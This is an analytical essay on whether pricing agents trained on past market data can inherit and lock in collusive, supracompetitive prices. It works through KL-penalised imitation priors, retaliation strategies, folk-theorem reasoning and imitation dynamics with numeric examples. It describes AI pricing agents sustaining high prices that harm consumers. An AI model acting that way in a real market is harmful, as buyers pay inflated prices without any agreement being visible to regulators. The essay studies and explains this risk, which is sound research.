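# Can AI pricing agents trained on existing markets lock in collusive prices?

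## How a pricing agent comes to copy the market it enters

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices, often many times a day and without a person approving each one. This software is now common in online retail. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite estimates that algorithms helped to price about a third of Amazon's best-selling products in 2015, and that more than 130 companies sold pricing software by 2021. Economists and competition authorities worry that these agents can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. Most of the research concerns agents that learn by trial and error. But a developer can also first train an agent on records of how established sellers set prices, and if those sellers overcharge, the agent may keep overcharging.

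In a hypothetical town, two shops sell rival versions of the same product, which costs each of them 1 per unit. Competition would bring both prices to about 1.47, but both shops have charged 1.70 for years. One shop closes and is replaced by a new seller, whose software supplier trains a pricing agent on the town's price records. The agent opens at 1.70 because that is what sellers in this town charge. The other shop has no reason to change its price, so customers keep paying more than they would under competition. Nobody at the new firm has spoken to the rival, and quite possibly nobody there knows that 1.70 is high.

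### Why developers start from old prices

A seller entering a market knows little about its rivals' costs or what buyers will pay, and has to learn by trying different prices. Each bad price loses money, and learning from scratch takes many trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the simulations on which most later work builds. At a middling setting, its pairs of self-learning agents took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, the pace that *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) takes from German petrol stations. Frick's more modern algorithm can cut the wait to about 50,000 rounds, which is still nearly six years.

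Researchers avoid the problem by using a simulator. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls this "simulator omnipotence", meaning that the researcher controls the process that produces the data and can easily generate millions of trial runs. A shop has no such simulator of its customers, but it does have a log of past prices and sales. Training an agent offline on such data can avoid the early losses, a point that *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) makes about pricing agents in general.

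Alibaba did something close to this on Tmall, its retail platform. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment that began in July 2018 and ran for months on thousands of items. The researchers had no simulator and feared that even a slightly wrong price could quickly lose a lot of money, so they pre-trained their agents on past sales and on earlier specialists' pricing decisions. They also confined each agent to the range between the product's lowest and highest prices over some past period. The agents outperformed managers who priced comparable goods by hand, which gives other firms a commercial reason to use the same approach.

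The Tmall agents learned from the platform's own prices, not those of rivals, and from the rewards in the log as well as the specialists' choices, so Tmall is not a case of copied overcharging. But the method would work the same way on a market-wide record, and two of its features would matter if the prices in that record were too high. It confines an agent to the historical price range, so the agent cannot reach the competitive price if no one charged a price that low during the period. Also, before launch, Liu and colleagues scored an agent only on records where its price was close to the one the seller had charged, so a price far from any already tried received no score.

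Gaps like this are common in price records because firms have usually charged only a limited set of prices, for operational or business reasons. *A Tale of Two Cities* (2024) warns that once some prices are missing from the data, it may be impossible to identify the best one. A developer may then reasonably keep the agent close to the recorded prices as a precaution, since an agent that behaves like experienced sellers looks safe. In the two-shop town, though, this precaution keeps the agent's price close to 1.70.

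### Four routes from past prices to a new agent

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way for a pricing agent to copy a market. The developer trains a model to predict the price that a recorded seller would post in given circumstances, and the agent posts that prediction. The training does not take profit into account. The model learns how sellers reacted to each other as well as the prices they charged, so if they answered every price cut with a cut, the agent will tend to do the same.

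A developer can also use the clone as an anchor for reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its prices by trial and error to raise profit. The clone becomes an imitation prior, a model of how observed sellers behave. The developer adds a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the agent's probability distribution over prices diverges from the prior's. The penalty's weight, λ, sets how closely the agent follows the prior. At zero the agent pursues profit alone, and at a high value it barely moves from the old prices. Frick's algorithm uses a similar penalty, but it pulls the agent towards uniformly random prices to keep it experimenting, whereas a penalty anchored to observed sellers would discourage experimenting.

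Past prices also influence pricing agents less visibly, through demand models. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales but leave out their rivals' prices. If rivals' prices rose and fell with the firm's own, buyers had no cheaper alternative when the firm raised its price, so the fitted curve understates how sensitive buyers are to price and the firm charges too much. When all firms start from the same average price, between the competitive and monopoly levels, prices can settle at that average.

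Developers have already trained large language models on huge bodies of text, so a firm can put one in charge of prices with no further training. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. Nobody yet knows what in their training leads them to avoid price wars. A firm can also include the market's history in the prompt. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave each agent a table of every firm's prices over the last 20 rounds.

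Developers who use cloning or a KL penalty choose to make the agent resemble the sellers on record, but an agent built on a demand model or a language model can come to resemble them without anyone having chosen it.

### What counts as a high price

Judging whether a price of 1.70 is too high requires a benchmark, and the usual one comes from the market model that Calvano and colleagues built. In it, two firms sell similar but not identical products, each unit costs the firm 1, and both firms set their prices simultaneously in each round. Buyers choose one of the two products or neither, and a firm's sales fall smoothly as its price rises relative to the alternatives.

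The competitive price in such a market is the price at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round (the one-shot Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) gives these prices as 1.4729 and 1.9250, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses the same values in its replication of the original study. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

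The competitive price here is 47 percent above cost. Because the products differ, a firm that raises its price keeps some of its customers, so competition never drives the margin to zero. A high margin alone therefore doesn't prove collusion. The competitive price also depends on the number of firms. In Lee's version of the market, which has four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so a price of 1.47 is competitive with two firms but above the competitive level with four. A developer who has price records but no data on costs and demand cannot tell whether the recorded prices are competitive.

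Researchers often report profits in place of prices, with the profit index

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

where π is the average profit per firm, π<sub>N</sub> the profit when both firms charge the competitive price, and π<sub>M</sub> the profit when both charge the monopoly price. The demand formula of Calvano and colleagues gives 0.223 for π<sub>N</sub> and 0.337 for π<sub>M</sub>. At 1.70 each shop earns 0.304 a round, so Δ = (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71.

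| Price at both firms | Profit per firm | Position between competitive (0) and monopoly (1) price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 0.160 | 2.27 | −0.55 |

A price of 1.70 is only halfway between the two benchmarks, but it earns the shops 71 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. An agent that copies even a moderate overcharge therefore gains most of what a cartel could. The last row shows that a low Δ is good for buyers only if prices are also low. Δ turns negative when prices fall below the competitive level, but also when they rise so far that buyers give up on the product. Lee met this problem in markets where all four sellers ran OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano. The firms captured none of the monopoly gain, but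 only because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

### High prices, tacit collusion and illegal agreement

Discussions of algorithmic pricing often run three claims together: that prices are high, that firms tacitly collude, and that firms broke the law.

High prices alone don't establish what caused them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that estimate demand by least squares, consider only the current round's profit, and cannot communicate with or punish each other. Their prices still repeatedly rise to collusive levels and then fall back.

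Tacit collusion means that firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the other to respond to a price cut. In the two-shop town, a shop that cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.57, its best price for a single round, earns 0.321 instead of 0.304, while its rival's profit drops to 0.235. The cut is profitable if the rival doesn't respond. But if the rival does, and both shops then spend even one round at the competitive price, the shop that cut first loses 0.081 in that round, nearly five times what it gained.

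Calvano and colleagues distinguish collusion from high prices alone, since high prices may only show that an algorithm failed to find a better strategy. They tested for collusion by forcing one agent to cut its price for a round. The other agent cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced that pattern in 1,024 pairs of agents, but they got much the same reaction when they forced an agent to *raise* its price. In all but one of the pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by abandoning its strategy. The simulations do produce high prices, on average about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, but the evidence that a threat of retaliation sustains them looks much weaker.

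A price that rests on the expectation of retaliation needs a different remedy from one that rests on a bad copy of the market. For consumers the distinction doesn't matter, because the harm comes from the prices themselves. Bichler and colleagues quote this argument about harm, and they adopt a definition of algorithmic collusion that requires only persistent supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without human design.

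Legality is a separate question. US law has worked for well over a century by banning backroom deals, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Proving a violation often requires some evidence of intentional coordination or an "exchange of wills", according to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes as legal those methods that reach the same outcome without an explicit agreement. The new seller in the two-shop town has exchanged nothing with anyone. Its legal position would be weaker if the training records had come from competitors' confidential files, the kind of data at issue in the US cases against RealPage, a vendor of rent-setting software.

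### Lock-in

Now suppose both shops use agents with a KL penalty, each anchored at 1.70. While the penalty is strong, high prices are expected because it lowers the agents' reward for charging anything else. The more interesting case is when the firms set λ to zero, so the agents maximize profit alone.

If each agent then picks its best price against the other's last one, both go to 1.57, then 1.52, then 1.49, and so on down to 1.47. The overcharge lasted only as long as the penalty did. But the agents may also have copied the old sellers' habit of responding to price cuts. In that case a cut may cost an agent more than it brings in, and the price can stay at 1.70. Lock-in means that high prices persist after the firms remove the penalty, because no agent gains by leaving them.

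Lock-in in the strict sense requires a price to survive trials of a lower one, not just to persist. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) uses "lock in" more broadly, for prices that stay put once the agents stop experimenting. In one of its results, firms remain at a high price because they never tried to undercut and so never learned that undercutting pays. The same mechanism can equally keep firms at the competitive price. An agent whose developer has switched off its learning may likewise go on charging 1.70 for as long as it runs, with or without a penalty. In both cases, a few trials of a lower price could be enough to bring the price down. A test for strict lock-in therefore has to let the agents search for a better price and run long enough for the rival's response to affect the outcome.

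## When copied prices sustain themselves: the theory

Whether the price stays at 1.70 after one shop tries a lower one depends on how the other shop responds. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, economists explained how sellers can keep prices high with no outside party to enforce an agreement. They had human managers in mind, but their reasoning depends only on the profits at stake and how each seller reacts to the others, so it also applies to pricing agents, including those that copied their reactions from someone else.

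### Noticing a price cut

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that the few sellers in a market would like to charge the monopoly price together. Each would earn more by secretly undercutting the others, so the group has to police itself. Stigler treated this policing as a problem of information. Once the other sellers notice a price cut, they match it and it stops bringing in extra customers, so the cuts that undermine a high price are the ones the others don't notice.

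Secret discounts become harder to hide as the number of customers grows. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any single discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one when 100 customers receive it, and is almost certain to when 1,000 do. Sellers can also infer a cut from the customers they lose, but customers leave for other reasons too. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. Someone who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation for 400 losses in 1,000 rounds. Stigler expected sellers to settle for prices not much above the competitive level where detection is slow or patchy, because a small margin leaves less to gain from cheating.

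Stigler thought the ideal way to detect price cuts was for a government buyer to open sealed bids in public and reveal every bidder's price. Posted prices on the web come close to that. An agent that reads its rivals' prices every hour sees a cut within the hour and doesn't have to infer it from lost sales, although it can still miss vouchers and privately negotiated discounts. When cuts are this easy to detect, whether high prices last depends on how the agent responds to them.

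### Punishing it

A small example will serve for the rest of the argument. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every round, and one seller's profit in that round depends on both choices:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 10 | 2 |
| Seller prices low | 14 | 6 |

In a single round, a seller earns 4 more by pricing low, whatever the rival does. Both sellers therefore price low and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both priced high. The low price is the competitive price in this market, and the high one is supracompetitive.

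Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed how repetition changes the outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe Friedman's strategies as particularly simple. The sellers keep to the high price until one of them deviates, then play the single-round equilibrium forever.

To see whether this deters a price cut, suppose each seller values a unit of profit in the next round at 0.8 of a unit now, so the discount factor δ is 0.8. A steady profit of 10 per round is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 in total. A seller that undercuts earns 14 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth 14 + 0.8 × 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 38. Undercutting therefore raises the seller's profit by 4 in the first round but lowers its total by 12.

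Less patient sellers would undercut anyway. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the minimum discount factor as g / (1 + g), where g is the one-round gain from undercutting divided by how much more each seller earns when both price high than when both price low. In the example both amounts are 4, so g is 1 and the minimum is 0.5. The argument also holds only if there is no known last round. If both sellers knew which round was last, each would undercut in that round, then in the round before, and so on back to the first.

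Friedman's threat is credible because a seller that looks only at its own profit will carry it out. Once the rival prices low for good, the low price earns the seller 6 and the high price earns it 2.

### Price wars that nobody started

When the threat works perfectly, nobody has to carry it out. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, saw this as a problem for studying real markets, because this kind of collusion produces only steady prices. They traced the problem to the assumption that firms can observe one another without error.

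In their own model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below, they all expand to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. Weak demand can set off this kind of price war even when no firm has cheated. The firms know this and still take part, because if they ignored low prices, any firm could overproduce without risking a price war. In one illustration, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger and each war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one war a year.

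Green and Porter showed that price wars can help sustain collusion, though observers had often read them as a sign that it was breaking down. They suggested the American rail freight industry of the 1880s as a real case. They thought such a complex scheme would normally rest on an explicit agreement, but allowed that a tacit one was logically possible. A clone of such a market could inherit the scheme without being a party to whatever agreement had produced it.

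### Too many equilibria

None of this shows that prices will be high. In the example, a seller whose rival always prices low earns 30 in total by doing the same, and only 26 by starting high and switching to low after one round. "Always low" on both sides is therefore also an equilibrium, and there are many others. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version of what economists call the folk theorem. If two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average profits can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against the most hostile rival. In the example a seller can always secure 6, so any common average between 6 and 10 qualifies, such as the 8 that both would earn by pricing high and low in alternate rounds.

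Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that equilibrium puts almost no restriction on the behaviour observed over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Almost any price history is compatible with some equilibrium, so something outside the theory has to determine which equilibrium firms play.

Laboratory experiments suggest that expectations do much of the selecting. Suppose that a seller in the example can follow one of two strategies. The conditional strategy prices high until the rival undercuts, and low for ever after that. The alternative always prices low. These are the seller's total profits at a discount factor of 0.8:

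| | Rival plays the conditional strategy | Rival always prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller plays the conditional strategy | 50 | 26 |
| Seller always prices low | 38 | 30 |

If the rival plays the conditional strategy with probability q, the seller expects 26 + 24q from the conditional strategy and 30 + 8q from always pricing low. The conditional strategy is better when q exceeds 0.25, so a seller should start high if it thinks the chance of meeting a conditional rival is one in three, but low if it thinks the chance is one in five.

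Dal Bó and Fréchette computed this threshold for the games in 15 papers, with 2,415participants. In the opening round of the seventh game, when players had some experience, 16 percent of choices were cooperative (the equivalent of pricing high) if the threshold was above one half, compared with 56 percent if it was below. A low threshold makes cooperation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The experiment closest to the worked example had the same discount factor and slightly different payoffs, which put its threshold at about 0.23, yet only 44 percent of opening choices in the seventh game were cooperative.

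In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues tested whether expectations were the cause. They let players exchange messages before a game in which fewer than 1 percent of choices after the opening round had been cooperative. The cooperation rate rose to 80 percent, although the payoffs were unchanged. Two pricing agents exchange no messages, but an imitation prior could have part of the same effect if it gives each agent a way of playing that the other can count on.

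### The penalty in a single round

The KL penalty turns a prior into behaviour in a way that can be written down exactly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used the penalty to build agents that play games such as Diplomacy both well and in a recognisably human way. Applied to prices, their objective is

U = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) v(a) − λ Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) ln[ p(a) / p<sub>0</sub>(a) ]

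where p(a) is the probability with which the agent charges price a, p<sub>0</sub>(a) is the probability that the imitation prior gives to that price, and v(a) is the expected profit from it, given what the rival does. The first sum is expected profit. The second is the KL divergence from the prior, which is zero when the agent copies the prior exactly.

At the best mix of prices, the agent can't gain by shifting a sliver of probability from one price to another. This requires v(a) − λ ln[ p(a) / p<sub>0</sub>(a) ] to be the same for every price. Rearranging, and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

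p(a) = p<sub>0</sub>(a) e<sup>v(a)/λ</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> p<sub>0</sub>(b) e<sup>v(b)/λ</sup>

Each price starts with its weight in the prior, and the agent scales that weight up or down according to profit. Differences in profit change the weights more when λ is small, and a large λ leaves the prior nearly intact. A price with zero weight in the prior keeps zero weight at any positive λ, however profitable it is.

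Now suppose the prior gives the high price a probability of 0.9 and the low price 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. In a single round, the low price earns 4 more whatever the rival does, so the agent's odds of pricing high are 9 × e<sup>−4/λ</sup>. At λ = 4, the odds are 3.3 to 1, and the agent prices high with probability 0.77. That probability falls to 0.14 at λ = 1 and 0.003 at λ = 0.5.

A prior that favors the high price more strongly only delays the drop to low prices. With a prior probability of 0.999 on the high price, the agent still chooses it half the time at λ = 0.58. But its chance of choosing the high price goes to zero as λ does, because the prior's odds stay fixed while the effect of the profit difference grows without limit. In a single-round game, a copied price therefore lasts only as long as the penalty, as it did in the two-shop town when each agent responded only to the other's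 last price.

### The penalty in a repeated game

The result changes when the agents choose between whole strategies. Let the prior put probability p<sub>0</sub> on the conditional strategy and the rest on always pricing low, and let the penalty apply once, to the choice between them. If the rival plays the conditional strategy with probability q, that strategy is worth 16q − 4 more than the alternative. The agent's odds of choosing it are therefore

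p<sub>0</sub> / (1 − p<sub>0</sub>) × e<sup>(16q − 4)/λ</sup>

In the single round, profit always pulled towards the low price. Here the direction of the pull depends on the rival. Suppose that both agents have the same prior and the same λ, and that each one's mix is the best reply to the other's, counting the penalty. (Jacob and colleagues proved that their algorithm for games like Diplomacy settles into an equilibrium of this kind.)

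With p<sub>0</sub> = 0.4 and a strong penalty, both agents play the conditional strategy about 40 percent of the time. At that rate, it is worth 2.4 more than always pricing low. As the penalty weight λ falls, each agent plays it more often, which makes it more valuable to the other. With p<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, the conditional strategy is worth 0.8 less than always pricing low, so each agent plays it less often as λ falls, which makes it less valuable to the other.

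| Penalty strength λ | Single round, prior 0.9: probability of the high price | Repeated game, prior 0.4: probability of the conditional strategy | Repeated game, prior 0.2: probability of the conditional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.14 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Totals in the repeated game are several times larger than profits in a single round, so a given λ binds less tightly there. The figures assume that the firms lower λ gradually from a high value.)

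As the penalty disappears, the agents settle on lasting high prices if the prior is above 0.25 and on low prices if it is below. The same happens if both firms remove the penalty overnight, because each agent then faces a rival that plays the conditional strategy either more or less often than the threshold. Without the penalty, the market has both equilibria regardless of the prior, and the prior determines which one the agents reach. The high-price outcome is lock-in in the strict sense because an agent that undercuts ends up 12 worse off.

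The more patient the agent, the less copied retaliation this takes. With these payoffs the threshold is (1 − δ) / δ, where δ is the discount factor. That gives 0.67 at a δ of 0.6, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. A firm that changes its prices every hour should hardly discount the next round, so almost any weight on the conditional strategy would be enough. But the relevant discount factor is the one in the agent's training objective. If a developer trains an agent to maximise only the current round's profit, δ is zero and no prior can lock the price in.

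More sellers make lock-in harder, at least when they choose independently. Boczoń and colleagues extended the calculation to games in which the high price holds only if every seller keeps to it. By their formula, a threshold of 0.25 with two sellers rises to 0.5 with three and 0.63 with four. If the rivals' choices are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them play the conditional strategy or none does, the threshold stays at 0.25. The independent version better fitted the behaviour of their human players. The correlated version may be more accurate for agents when one vendor supplies every seller with the same model, because the agents would then probably behave alike.

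Boczoń and colleagues also changed the number of players halfway through some sessions, from four to two or from two to four. With experience, players came to behave more like groups that had always been the new size. If agents adapt in the same way, a high price they inherited from a market of two sellers may not last once two more enter.

### What a calm market leaves out of its records

The weak point of the argument is the supposed source of the 0.25. The threshold applies to the prior's weight on a *strategy*, while a price record shows only what sellers did in the situations that came up. Suppose two sellers have followed Friedman's scheme for years without either cutting its price. Their record contains only high prices, and two sellers who would have priced high no matter what happened would have left the same record.

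A clone trained on such data learns the price level. Its response to a rival's price cut depends on how the model happens to generalise to a situation absent from its training data. The sellers who are best at deterring price cuts therefore leave the least evidence of how they do it. Stigler noted a similar bias in the literature on conspiracies, where cartels that avoid ruinous price-cutting are less likely to appear.

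A clone that has learned the high price but not the retaliation is easy to exploit. If it prices high whatever happens, a rival that prices low earns 14 a round, or 70 in total, compared with 50 for keeping to the high price. The clone earns 2 a round, or 10 in total. Suppose the rival knows only that the clone will retaliate with probability c and will otherwise keep pricing high. Undercutting then earns the rival an expected 38c + 70(1 − c), so keeping to the high price is at least as profitable only if c is at least 0.625. This threshold is much higher than 0.25 because the rival can now profit from discovering that the clone won't retaliate.

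The KL penalty can hurt the clone's owner. Suppose the clone has almost never seen a low price and puts 0.99 on the high one even after a rival has undercut it. At λ = 1, it will still price high with probability 0.64 in each round, against a rival that is certain to price low. The firm adopted the penalty as a precaution, but here it often keeps the agent from responding to the price cut. If the prior contains no retaliation at all, the low price earns 4 more in every round, just as in the single-round game, so even with repeated play the high price disappears when the penalty is removed.

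Research on learning from logged data supports the same conclusion. In *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report Cui and Du's result that learning an equilibrium from a fixed dataset requires data on cases in which one player deviates while the others keep to their strategies. In a pricing record, those are the rounds in which one seller undercut and the other had not yet reacted. Chen and Zhang's own method uses a KL penalty, which doesn't make up for missing rounds of this kind. The data must still cover one-player deviations, though from a known reference strategy instead of an equilibrium that has yet to be found.

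Markets with occasional price wars provide better training data than stable ones. In Green and Porter's illustration, about 40 weeks of restricted output precede each ten-week price war, so sellers behave competitively in a fifth of all weeks. A clone trained on that history would at least have examples of sellers dropping their prices together. But only one week triggers each war, so three years of weekly data would contain about three triggers. The clone might learn that low prices last ten weeks at a time without learning what triggers them.

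### When the high price survives anyway

Missing punishments are less of an obstacle if the recorded sellers matched each other's prices. A seller that matches charges whatever its rival charged in the previous round. This is a milder response than Friedman's, because the seller raises its price again when the rival does. Against a clone that matches, a rival that undercuts for one round and then returns to the high price earns 14, then 2, then 10 a round forever. This totals 47.6, which is 2.4 less than it would earn by never cutting. Undercutting for good brings 38, as before. Matching is therefore enough to protect the high price, and it lets that price return after a single cut.

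Matching is also easier to learn than a threat that nobody carries out, because it shows up in the data whenever prices move. The movements need not have been retaliation. If two sellers lowered their prices a day apart because their supplier had become cheaper, a clone may learn to follow its rival down. A seller thinking of undercutting that clone has the same reason to hold back as if the clone had learned from a cartel. Records from a market where prices often moved for innocent reasons may therefore produce a clone that sustains a high price better than one trained on a market where prices never moved.

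An agent with a weak enough penalty could also learn to retaliate from its own profits, whatever its training data contained. Once a rival prices low, the low price earns 6 and the high price earns 2. But the same pursuit of profit leads the agent to undercut first, unless it already expects retaliation. Each agent has to learn that the other retaliates before their experiments bring the price down, and with Friedman's punishment the price cannot rise again afterwards. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, trained agents reached high prices and answered a forced price cut with cuts of their own, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso question whether prices stay high because of the threat of retaliation.

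High prices seem most likely to last when both firms' agents carry the same prior, perhaps because the firms bought from the same vendor. While the penalty is strong, neither agent undercuts, so neither learns whether the other would retaliate, and a clone that an unpenalised rival could exploit is safe against an identical clone. If the shared prior contains enough retaliation, the high price survives when the penalty is removed, as the threshold implies. If it contains none, the first firm to remove the penalty could earn 70 instead of 50, and the high price ends once its agent tries a lower one. Each firm therefore has a strong motive to experiment, if it knows about the opportunity. But a firm that adopted the penalty because experiments looked risky may never find out, and its customers will keep paying the high price even though it is not locked in under the strict definition.

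Retaliation may not have to be common, either. Fudenberg and Maskin studied long games with a known end, in which rational players would never cooperate. They showed that if the game is long enough, cooperation can be supported by even a small chance that a player is "irrational" in the sense of being committed to retaliating, for whatever reason. An agent whose penalty holds it to a copied conditional strategy is this type of player, and a firm could build one without meaning to. But Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that other kinds of commitment can support almost any other outcome, so the result is not evidence that prices will be high.

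Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, used a procedure close to the one in the worked example. In a repeated game with the same incentive structure, they rewarded agents for imitating recorded human play, then phased the reward out. The agents ended up close to the human behaviour, with higher payoffs. Neither could gain much by deviating, at most about a thousandth of the maximum gain under the human strategies.

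## Models and laboratory experiments on firms that copy each other

Copying does not always keep prices high. Under the rule "imitate the best", each firm copies the firm that made the most profit in the last round. Vega-Redondo (1997) proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that firms following this rule end up charging less than the competitive price. This is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that imitation preserves an overcharge.

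### Why copying the best-paid rival lowers prices

In Vega-Redondo's model, firms choose how much to produce, and a single market price falls as total output rises. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with four firms. The price is 90 minus total output, and producing q units costs a firm q²/2.

| Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (collusion) | 50 | 450 |
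| 15 (Nash equilibrium) | 30 | 337.5 |
| 18 (perfect competition) | 18 | 162 |

So far, "the competitive price" has meant the Nash price of 30. Under perfect competition the price is lower, because each firm ignores its own effect on the price and expands until its last unit costs as much to make as it sells for.

Suppose all four firms produce 15 and one raises its output to 16. The price drops to 29 and that firm's profit falls from 337.5 to 336. The other three get the same lower price but have no extra sales, so their profits fall further, to 322.5. The firm that raised its output now earns the most, even though its own profit fell, so the others copy it. Once all four produce 16, each earns only 288.

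| All firms start at | One firm moves to | Its profit | Each rival's profit | Do the rivals copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 478.5 | 440 | Yes |
| 15 | 14 | 336 | 352.5 | No |
| 15 | 16 | 336 | 322.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 17 | 178.5 | 180 | No |
| 18 | 19 | 142.5 | 144 | No |

The climb stops at 18. A firm that cuts from 18 to 17 raises its own profit from 162 to 178.5, but its rivals now earn 180, so it copies them and goes back to 18.

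The proof relies on firms occasionally choosing an output at random by mistake. Without mistakes, four firms that all produce 10 would stay there forever, because they would see nothing else to copy. If one firm happens to choose 18, it earns more than its rivals, whatever other output they all produce. A single mistake can therefore move the whole market to 18, but it takes at least two to move it away. As mistakes become rarer, the market spends almost all its time at 18.

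Pricing agents choose prices, not quantities. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the theorem to some price-setting markets with complementary products, but the two shops sell competing ones. Their demand formula still leads to a similar result. Each shop's sales are proportional to e<sup>−4p</sup>, where p is its price, so its profit is proportional to (p − 1)e<sup>−4p</sup>, with the same multiplier for both shops. Profit is therefore highest relative to the rival's at a price of 1.25, and a shop charging that price earns more than a rival charging any other. If both shops copied whichever shop earned more and sometimes made mistakes, the price would fall from 1.70 to 1.25, well below the competitive price of 1.47.

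### One imitator against a patient rival

Imitating the best is also hard to exploit. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people played a two-firm market against computers running various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every rule except imitating the best. The paper proves that in many symmetric two-player games, including common models of duopoly, no opponent can out-earn the imitator by more than a limited total, even over infinitely many rounds. The exceptions resemble rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can always find an action that beats the one the imitator has just copied.

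The guarantee covers only the gap between the two players' profits, so it doesn't imply low prices. Suppose two shops both charge 1.70. One copies whichever shop earned more, and the other is a patient profit-maximiser. If the patient shop cuts its price to 1.57, it gains for one round. The imitator then follows, and each shop earns 0.262 instead of 0.304. If the patient shop went back to 1.70, the imitator wouldn't follow, because the shop with the higher price would earn less. The patient shop therefore does better to leave its price at 1.70. Two imitators that make mistakes, by contrast, would bring the price down.

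### Longer memories and changing rules

Vega-Redondo's firms also remember only the last round. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003) note in *Imitation* that Bergin and Bernhardt, and also Alós-Ferrer, obtained different results for firms with longer memories. The four-firm example suggests why, since a firm that remembers earning 337.5 at an output of 15 has no reason to copy a rival that earned 336 at 16.

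Judging outputs by their average profit over many rounds can even favour collusion. The first firm to raise its output from 10 to 11 earns 478.5, but once the others have followed, each earns 445.5. If the firms still remember earning 450 at an output of 10, they will soon rate 10 above 11.

Ding and colleagues let firms change their rule for choosing output as well as the output itself. Some firms imitate the most profitable firm, and others choose the output that would have been most profitable against their rivals' last choices (a best response). From time to time, a firm adopts the rule with the highest average profit, though it occasionally picks a rule by mistake.

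A single mistake of this kind can end perfect competition. If one of four firms producing 18 each switches to best responses, it cuts its output to 12 and earns 216. Its rivals earn 270 in that round but earned only 162 in earlier rounds, so their average may well be below 216. They can then switch to best responses too, and each firm's output settles at 15.

From there, further mistakes can lead to collusion. Once the firms have drifted back to imitation, one of them may raise its output to 24 by mistake and earn more than the others. They copy it, and the price falls to zero. A firm that then cuts its output to 10 earns 30 while its rivals lose 96 each, so they follow it to the collusive output without any firm having threatened retaliation.

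This is a weak reason to expect high prices. If firms choose the wrong rule as often as the wrong output, any common output from 0 to 60 can be a long-run outcome in the example. If they choose the wrong rule less often, the only two long-run outcomes are best responders producing 15 and imitators producing 18.

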